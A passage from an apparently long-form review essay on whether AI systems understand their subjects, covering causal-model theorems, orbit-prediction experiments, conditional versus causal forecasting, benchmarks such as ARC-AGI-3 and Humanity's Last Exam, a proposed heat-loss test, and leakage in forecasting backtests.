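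Nobody could build this machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible conversations of 80 words, about one for each atom in the observable universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable to show that giving good answers and understanding are different things. But no real machine could store a table that large, so one that gives good answers to enough questions its makers could not have foreseen must be working some of them out.

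In a 2020 paper about language models, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what it means. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but then the person at the other end writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

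Bender and Koller put the question about the bear to GPT-2, an early language model, and got useless replies, but today's chatbots give sensible ones. This shows that text alone can carry far more practical information than the octopus story suggests. It doesn't refute the argument about meaning, because the chatbots learned from a vast amount of text about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had seen only two people's messages. Bender and Koller also limited their claim to systems trained on text alone. Developers now train leading models on images too, and reward them when their code passes tests.

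### Why enough success would require a causal model

The opposite argument is that a system can succeed in enough different conditions only if it has learned how causes work. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent making a decision whose result also depends on a set of causally linked variables. Someone may intervene on any of these variables, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount, or may choose at random among several such interventions.

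According to the theorem, if the agent makes the best possible decision after every such intervention, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a complete causal model of everything that affects the result. The model shows which variables cause which, and with what probabilities.

The barometer shows how the reconstruction works. An agent bets on whether it will rain, without seeing any instruments. An experimenter tells it that with probability m he will push the needle down, and that otherwise he will seed the clouds, which always brings rain. Since pushing the needle doesn't affect the weather, the chance of rain is

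0.2m + (1 − m) = 1 − 0.8m.

The agent should bet on rain until m reaches 62.5%, where the chance of rain is 50%, and against rain after that. From the point where the agent switches, we can calculate that it puts the chance of rain after a push at 20%, even if it never states a probability. An agent that thought pushing the needle down raised the chance of rain to 70% would never switch, so at m = 90% it would bet on rain and lose 72% of the time. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model.

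The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the result, just as a bet on rain doesn't change the weather.
- The best decision depends on how likely the variables' values are. Otherwise an agent could do well without knowing anything about them.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a cause changes the result without ever changing its average.
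- The agent copes with interventions on every variable, including those it can't observe.

We can recover an approximate causal model even from an imperfect agent, as long as it always comes close to the best possible result. The model may miss weak causal links, but its errors shrink proportionally as the agent improves. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make nearly the best decisions.

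They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge these patients' risks without retraining, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that matched her in every such situation would need the same knowledge.

The last assumption in the list is the hardest to meet because no test could include every intervention. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with only some interventions would reveal only part of the causal model. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), extends the approach to agents whose actions change their surroundings. It also finds an exception for agents that never have to plan more than one step ahead, which can act perfectly without learning how their surroundings respond.

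The theorem doesn't answer Block's objection, because an enormous table listing the best decision after every intervention would meet its conditions, and we could extract a causal model from the table although nothing in it reasons. Similarly, anyone could work out causes by asking Deutsch's oracle about enough experiments. When Richens and Everitt write that no control can be robust without "understanding", they put the word in quotation marks and mean only that the system has learned a causal model. On Woodward and Grimm's account, that is much of what understanding requires. Hills would also want the system to use the model to give explanations, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

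### A model that predicts orbits

The theorem allows for a system that predicts very well in familiar conditions without having learned what causes what. Vafa, Chang and colleagues built one in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that could predict orbits as Kepler did had also learned Newton's law.

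Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999) on solar systems that weren't in its training data. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. A system that had learned Newton's laws should have been able to do this easily, but the model's force predictions were poor.

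To find out what law the model was following, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. The same program recovered Newton's law from a model that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

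They found something similar with Othello, a board game. Models that almost always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board usually allowed the same moves as the real one. The models had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, which was all their training required.

The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without a grasp of forces, but not that today's leading systems lack one. The model was tiny by current standards and was trained only on orbits, whereas a large language model's training data includes many explanations of Newton's law. The orbit data also included no cases of anyone interfering with a planet, so it did little to favor Newton's account over Kepler's.

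Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins. The model never properly learned which bins were next to each other, so it couldn't measure the distances it needed to work out gravity. Liu and colleagues gave their models exact coordinates instead, and added small random errors during training so that the models learned to recover from their own mistakes.

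What the models then learned depended on how much of the orbit they could see. The table shows how accurately the researchers could read each quantity from a model's internal activity, measured by R², where 1 is perfect.

| Positions the model could see | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models given more of the orbit encoded the ellipse more precisely and made better predictions. Someone choosing between them by accuracy would therefore have chosen Kepler's approach over Newton's.

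Liu and colleagues think that a model that has learned the forces would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. One test could be to send a second star past the planet, so that the orbit is no longer an ellipse. Their problem was also easier than the original one, since every sun had the same mass. Finding a quantity in a model's activity also doesn't prove that the model uses it to make predictions.

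### Conditional and causal forecasts

The difference between Kepler's and Newton's kinds of knowledge matters to anyone who uses forecasts to make decisions. A conditional forecast gives the probability of A if we learn that B has happened, written P(A | B). A causal forecast gives the probability of A if somebody makes B happen, written P(A | do(B)). For the barometer, P(rain | needle low) is 70% and P(rain | do(needle low)) is 20%.

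*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, reports that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

Elections have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten points out that a bad economy can cause a party to win and then continue after the election, so that the party seems to have caused it. Suppose that a challenger is more likely to win when the economy is already bad, and that the result has no effect on the economy:

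| Economy before the election | Probability | Challenger wins | Bad economy a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 60% | 30% | 20% |

The correct conditional forecast for a bad economy a year after the election is 52% if the challenger wins and 28% if she loses, but the correct causal forecast is 40% either way. A voter who relied on the conditional forecasts would think that electing the challenger nearly doubled the risk.

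The remedy is to forecast separately for each state of the economy before the election. Within each row of the table, the winner makes no difference. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Scott Alexander that an AI could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but manageable for a program. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

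The method works only if the forecaster holds fixed everything that affects both the election and the economy, but none of the consequences of the election. Holding next year's tax rates fixed, for instance, would hide one of the main ways the winner affects the economy. So the forecaster already needs to know roughly what causes what, and it needs accurate frequencies as well. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a formal result that neither observed frequencies nor causal assumptions alone can determine the effects of an intervention.

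Sometimes the important variable is a person's private intention. Dynomight imagines that Tesla's board uses a prediction market to decide whether to fire Elon Musk, with all bets cancelled unless he is fired. Traders may think that a new chief executive would do slightly better. But if they have heard a rumour that the chair wants to ruin Musk, his dismissal would suggest that the rumour was true and that she might damage the company next. Traders would then predict a lower share price if Musk were fired, even though firing him would itself raise the price.

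Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed making decisions with such markets, replied that traders would settle on the most profitable conditional probability, and that decision-makers should use this one. But he had warned in 2013 that prices can mislead when decision-makers know things that traders don't. An AI forecaster has the same problem if the person asking hasn't explained why she is considering the decision. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch advises customers to use a separate function for choices they control, so the company at least asks its system the right question.

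### How well AI answers "what if" questions

AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on ordinary questions, but there is less evidence on conditional questions, and it is less favourable. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts in about late 2025 and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. They didn't seem to fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expect gradual improvement. In November 2026 they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

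An older result suggests the same thing. In 2024, Karger and colleagues asked language models about combinations of events, such as whether two things would both happen. The best model's Brier score was 0.130, worse than the superforecasters' 0.076. But the researchers calculated the superforecasters' answers from their forecasts of the separate events, assuming that the events were independent, rather than asking them about the combinations.

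Causal forecasts are harder to test, because only one version of history happens. If a challenger wins an election, nobody can observe the economy that would have followed her defeat. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60 and predict what will happen between turns 90 and 270. The researchers can also load the saved game, change one thing and run it again, which gives them an outcome to check causal forecasts against.

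The experiments so far cover two changes in a game, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. For each change, all nine models tested forecast the altered game better, on average, when they were told about the change. The gains ranged from 0.013 to 0.062. This is some evidence that the models can use information about an intervention, though the game is hard for them. On questions without any change, their average Brier scores were between 0.220 and 0.313, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

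A control test on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition, not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%, so the model seems to have drawn the wrong conclusions from the change.

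The researchers describe these tests as demonstrations. They have not yet released the conditional questions, so nobody can use the game to compare conditional with causal forecasting. Each altered game has also run only once, so luck could strongly affect the results. In a pilot with ten people, the group's forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, so there isn't a useful human baseline yet. Because Freeciv's rules are public, a model may have learned what a republic does from them instead of inferring it from the report.

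Randomised trials assign treatments by chance, so predicting a trial's result is a real-world test of causal forecasting. The studies in which GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra predicted the effects of social and economic experiments therefore show that AI can already make some kinds of useful causal forecast. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) examined 40 cases based on published research into real policies. It found that models could use what they knew about causes, but failed when the correct answer was counterintuitive. Governments most need advice in those cases, because they can guess the intuitive answers themselves.

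## Tests of human-level understanding

An oracle like Deutsch's would get full marks on any test of prediction, so we need other kinds of test to find out whether a system understands a subject as well as people do. Researchers have tried conversation, expert exams, unfamiliar games and asking for examples of a concept. AI now equals or beats the human score on some of these tests, but several of them measure something other than understanding.

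### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this three-party version with several chatbots. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that their first two studies involved 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge had five minutes to chat with both parties. Some chatbots had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew a lot of internet slang.

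| Chatbot | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing the character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

The judges had to pick which of two conversation partners was human, and they picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time and the real person only 27%. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judges could only guess. A score of 73% means they could often tell the two apart but thought the machine was the person. When Jones and Bergen gave 205 new participants fifteen minutes instead of five, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17%.

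Most judges made small talk about daily life and opinions. They tended to take spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a real person, so a chatbot could improve its score by hiding what it knew. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

The effect of the instructions supports him, because GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge whether or not it was playing the character, yet its score doubled when it did. A pass therefore shows that a system can imitate a person in casual conversation, and a failure doesn't show that it understands less than a person. Expert judges could ask more probing questions about their subject, but they might then identify the machine by its better answers.

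### Questions that only experts can answer

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tests AI models with 2,500 questions rather than conversation. The questions cover dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities, and each has a definite answer that is hard to find online. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes.

The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly, so the first scores were bound to be low. The University of Sydney (2026) reports that GPT-4o got 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 got 8%. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it was right on about 58% of the questions it attempted. Newer models have probably done better.

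The human score is much less certain. *ReThinker* (2026) gives an average of over 90% for human experts but doesn't identify who measured it. That figure is plausible only if each expert answered questions in their own field. If a specialist's field makes up 2% of the exam, and she can answer 90% of those questions and 3% of the rest, she would score about 5% overall. Fable 5 would then be far ahead of any individual but well behind a panel with a specialist for every question.

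Rejecting the questions that models could answer can also raise the share of questions with wrong official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will appear to have failed, and the question will stay in. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the rest. After the filter, the share with a wrong answer rises to about 21%, unless human reviewers catch the errors. A system that knew everything could therefore score well below 100%, and a score very close to 100% might mean that the system had seen the answers.

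Scale AI, which helped create the exam, writes in *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not alone suggest that a system could do research by itself. High accuracy also would not show how much the system understands. A question about a bone in an obscure bird may need only a good memory, while one about an unfamiliar equation may need a long chain of reasoning, yet each is worth one mark.

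### Learning a new game

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that we should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. A program that plays chess very well after millions of practice games may be less intelligent by this measure than a child who learns to play decently in a week.

Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, has had three versions. In the first two, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the third version, a set of small video games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games use no words or cultural symbols, so general knowledge is little help.

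The score for each level of a game depends on how many actions the AI takes to finish it:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns only a little extra, and later levels count for more. Time spent thinking doesn't affect the score.

| Version | Early result | GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 |
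|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20% (winner of the 2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% (best leading model at launch) | 99.9% |

The November scores come from AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI* (2026), which lists published results. Scores on the third version rose very fast. In July the best was still 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

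Astra's 99.9% score depended on what it could remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives 79% and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the same two set-ups.

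The second set-up is the fairer comparison with people, who could remember what they were thinking on the previous move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but rules out software made for the benchmark. He has good reason to exclude it. With software that Duke University researchers had built using three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but stayed at 0% on a different one.

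Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In a separate test that let it write code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols. It also checked the program's predictions against what happened in the game. This is better evidence of understanding than a correct exam answer, because the model had to act to find out what depended on what.

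The test still covers very little of what people understand. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra was also efficient only in the number of actions it took. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Explanations and "what if" questions

*Towards a benchmark for scientific understanding in humans and machines* (2024), by Kristian Barman, Sascha Caron, Tom Claassen and Henk de Regt, proposes a test that comes closer to what most theories mean by understanding. It treats understanding as an ability to do certain things, so the same questions can test a person and a machine. Some questions ask for information, some for an explanation, and some for what would happen if circumstances were different.

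For example, an information question about salting icy roads might be what salt does to ice. The answer is that salt melts it. A student could explain this by saying that salt water freezes at a lower temperature than pure water. A "what if" question might be whether salting would work at −25°C. It wouldn't, because even very salty water freezes at about −21°C. Somebody who had only memorised that salt melts ice would probably get this wrong.

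Many "what if" questions can be answered without exact figures, and de Regt doesn't think understanding requires them either. A student could therefore get credit for saying that sugar would also melt ice, without knowing how much it would take.

Barman and his co-authors propose a way to build a benchmark but don't report scores for people or AI. A pass would be strong evidence that a system knows what depends on what, if the questions were new. The question about −25°C is a poor test of a language model because many websites explain when road salt stops working. Explanations are also harder to mark than short answers, and a marker may give too much credit for fluent writing.

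### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work well for people partly because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake in the haikus they write. An examiner can therefore learn a lot from a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the same is true of AI only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

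They put the argument formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that classifies every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

No person could answer every question in S correctly and still misunderstand the concept, but a model might if it can interpret the concept in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

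"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to say whether examples fitted it, produce an example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

| Task | Answers wrong, all models | Best model | Worst model |
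|---|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report a figure of 0.55 for classification, but they doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time, not 55%. GPT-4o clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked it to classify its own examples in a fresh conversation, it contradicted itself about a third of the time. A smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, did so less than 2% of the time.

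The study's main weakness is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues looked at the models' failures and judged that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make them. This is convincing for some of the examples they print, but many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the 40% is specific to machines. The researchers also did their own grading of the definitions, and lenient grading would make the gap between defining a concept and using it look larger.

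Some failures may also have little to do with a model's grasp of concepts. Language models process text in chunks of letters and never hear the words, so a model could know what a rhyme scheme is and still misjudge which words rhyme. Similarly, a colour-blind person can understand what traffic lights mean and still have trouble telling red from green.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a definition was too easy a keystone. They found that also requiring several correct classifications only modestly improved performance on later questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly, and someone with 95% accuracy would fail that test 40% of the time.

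A second, automated test covered a wider range of subjects. A model wrote new questions related to one it had already answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. Its grades were wrong about 31% of the time on average. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. The figure could also be too high, because the test counts careless mistakes as misunderstandings.

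All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are little evidence of how often models from late 2026 make mistakes. The data are public, so anyone can give the same questions to a current model. Repeating the study would be much more informative if people who had defined the concepts correctly also answered the questions.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

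A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well researchers establish construct validity. They warn that a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the ability being tested can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and bad policy, and they offer a checklist for designers of new benchmarks.

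Turing test scores are weakly linked to the ability the test is meant to measure, because typing errors can raise a chatbot's score. The link is stronger for ARC-AGI, because working out the rules of a new game is an example of the skill Chollet wanted to measure. But even a test with good questions can give misleading results if the answers leak, the human score is unreliable, or the scores reach the maximum.

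Leakage can occur even if a model hasn't seen the exact questions. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's standard colour code (3 is green, 6 is magenta), which the instructions didn't mention. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably included a lot of ARC material. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so that it no longer has to learn anything new during the test.

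Test makers usually keep some questions private to keep models from being trained on them, as ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam do. But to test a company's model, they have to send the company those questions. ARC Prize at first declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have had to retain the questions under its own rules.

Human scores can vary as much as AI scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of 83.8%, based on 40 of the public puzzles. A model that scored 90% would be above human level if the baseline were 83.8%, but below it if the baseline were 97%.

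For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if just two of the ten finished it. A typical person would therefore score less than 100%. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so on hard levels Astra was compared with the better players.

Some participants may not have tried hard. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and only $5 more for each game they solved, so they lost little money by moving on from a difficult game. Successful attempts typically took 8.1 minutes, while unsuccessful ones took 5.9. The foundation excluded people who rushed through games with minimal effort, but others may have given up on games they could have solved.

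Once scores reach the maximum, a test can't show how far ahead a system is. People of high ability could solve over 97% of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort, so it couldn't distinguish a clever person from a brilliant one, or either of them from a system better than both. Astra almost reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 less than eight months after the test's release. A test of understanding beyond the human level needs questions that the most able people fail, and some way to mark the answers.

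### A test design for one subject

The following design tests whether an AI understands heat loss in houses as well as heating engineers do. Heat loss suits this test because the physics is well known, the outcomes are easy to measure, and researchers can change one thing at a time. The engineers should be experienced and earn more for more accurate predictions.

The first stage uses unseen cases. Researchers wait until the AI's training has ended, so the answers can't be in its training data. They then put thermometers in 200 houses, turn off the heating at 10 p.m. and record the temperature at 6 a.m. The AI and 30 engineers receive the same description of each house and the night's weather, and predict the reading. The researchers also make predictions with a simple formula fitted to other houses, to show how accurate ordinary statistics can be.

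In the second stage, the researchers change something about the house. They might open a window, hang thick curtains or put forty barrels of water in the living room. They should include changes that make no difference, such as painting the boiler red, and changes that reverse a familiar pattern. For example, insulated houses are usually warmer, but on a hot afternoon insulation can keep a house cooler. An AI that had learned only the usual pattern would get this wrong. The researchers can also use a simulation to calculate the effects of changes they couldn't make in a real house, such as altering how well air conducts heat.

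In the third stage, the AI and an engineer each write 200 words on why a house cools as it does, for each of 20 houses. They write before seeing the questions their readers will have to answer, so they can't simply include the answers.

The last stage tests whether these explanations help other people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to four groups:

- One group reads the AI's explanation of a house.
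- One reads the engineer's explanation of the same house.
- One sees the AI's predictions for ten altered versions of the house, without reasons.
- One sees only the description of the house.

Each volunteer then predicts whether the house would be warmer or colder after 20 further changes. The group that sees only predictions has, in effect, a limited version of Deutsch's oracle. If this group does as well as the group that reads the AI's explanation, the explanation has added nothing useful.

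Each group needs twice as many volunteers as the formula for comparing two forecasters gives, because the groups contain different people. If the volunteers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 35 people per group are enough to detect a 10-point improvement. Detecting a 3-point difference between the AI's explanations and the engineers' requires about 390 per group. The volunteers should be spread across all 20 houses, because a result from one house might depend on one unusually good piece of writing.

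An explanation could also make people too trusting. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) counts the ability to challenge claims, and reject them when necessary, as part of understanding. A fifth group could therefore read AI explanations with one false statement added, such as "heat escapes only through the roof." If they notice the mistake less often than people who read an engineer's explanation containing it, the AI's writing may be persuading them without helping them to think.

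The stages are most informative together. In the table, "good" means that the AI's score differs from the engineers' by no more than a margin the researchers chose in advance.

| Unseen houses | Altered houses | Explanations help readers | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | No | The AI has learned what usually happens |
| Good | Good | No | It knows what depends on what but explains it badly |
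| Poor | Poor | Yes | It repeats good explanations that it can't apply |
| Good | Good | Yes | It understands this subject about as well as the engineers |

The last result wouldn't satisfy Searle, and it would apply only to heat in houses. It would still be much better evidence than a high exam score, because memorised answers couldn't produce it. The third result shows why the volunteers' improvement isn't enough by itself. A good physics textbook would also help them, but it can't predict the temperature of a house.

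## Questions whose answers cannot be checked

A superior vantage point would be most useful on questions whose answers cannot be checked, because people have no other good way to find out. Nobody can score a forecast for 2076 until 2076, after the decisions it was meant to inform. A government that bans a drug cannot observe the crime rate it would have had without the ban. Philosophers disagree about what would settle whether people have free will, and about whether ethical questions have correct answers at all. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for an answer key, most of which are better at exposing errors than at showing that a system is right.

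### Testing on past events

In a backtest, researchers ask a system to forecast as if it were some past date, then score its forecasts against what happened next. This takes hours instead of years, but it works only if the system has had no access to information from after that date, which is hard to ensure.

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Its makers said that it beat experienced human forecasters and did about as well as crowds of them. They had tested it on past questions, using a search engine's date filter to keep the bot from seeing later news. A critic then searched Google for an Israeli attack on Iran, limiting the results to October 2023 or earlier, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained news from April 2024. The bot's code also checked when articles had been updated,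 but the critic doubted that those dates were reliable.

Danny Halawi, who worked on ForecastBench, reran the bot on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. Its Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, so the bot was about halfway between the crowd and the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. Live contests were consistent with this result, as bots still trailed Metaculus's professionals by a wide margin in early 2025, though some readers wanted a second rerun before they trusted the first.

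Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe subtler leaks. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returns pages about American politics, because the search engine has since learned why people look up that date. A model's stated training cut-off is not a guarantee either. GPT-4o denied knowing about anything after October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November. (They admit that it may have guessed, because people were already discussing the visit in October.)

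The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose that in 2025 someone tests a system on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows the answer was settled by 2025 can rule out "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy for similar reasons. Questions written from news reports after the event are worse. One asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

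Many researchers look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on events after their cut-offs, which the models couldn't have memorised, and four still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its cut-off than about later ones, and this produces the same pattern of scores as leakage. They prove that no amount of ordinary backtest data can distinguish the two.

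Even a slight leak of the outcome can greatly improve a score. Suppose that a forecaster who has not seen the outcome would give 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

To test for leakage, Zhang and Stadie use information from outside the backtest. They check whether a model's errors jump suddenly at its cut-off, since memorised results stop abruptly there while general knowledge should fade gradually. They also compare the model with one that has an earlier cut-off. They found signs of leakage in one leading model, and no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five others that had looked suspicious. Backtests can therefore still be useful, though both methods could miss a small leak.

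Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't help. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. The paper instead proposes breaking a model's reasoning into separate claims and using a program to admit only those it can trace to an early enough source.

### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. Talkie is probably the largest such model with a cut-off before the Second World War. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They then measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and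 1960s, and then levelled off.

When asked about the future, talkie answered that a second world war was doubtful and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. One wrong answer is weak evidence that it forecasts badly, since many well-informed people in 1930 would have agreed. The answer is also odd, because Levine and colleagues found that some details of the war and of the division of Germany had leaked into talkie's training text, so a model can evidently have leaked knowledge and not use it.

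Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced how such leaks happen. Their model, TypewriterLM, was trained on 54 billion tokens of text meant to end in 1913, but it had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The filter had let in later volumes of journals founded before 1913, because library catalogues often date a journal by its first issue. The leaks were small, as TypewriterLM and talkie could say something correct about fewer than 1% of the events after their cut-offs. But both models also did poorly on earlier events. By a strict standard, talkie correctly described 34.5% of them, and the best version of TypewriterLM only 6.2%.

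The main limit of the method is that talkie is a weak model. On a test of common sense, it does about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, so we can learn little from its failures about what a leading system could have predicted in 1930. Levine and colleagues think that enough old text survives to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT, which is still far behind today's best models.

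History also provides few independent tests. A forecaster in 1930 who failed to predict the Second World War would have been wrong about borders, trade and population for the same reason. Even if researchers trained a new model for every starting date, the years since 1700 contain only about sixteen separate 20-year periods, and little text survives from the earliest of them.

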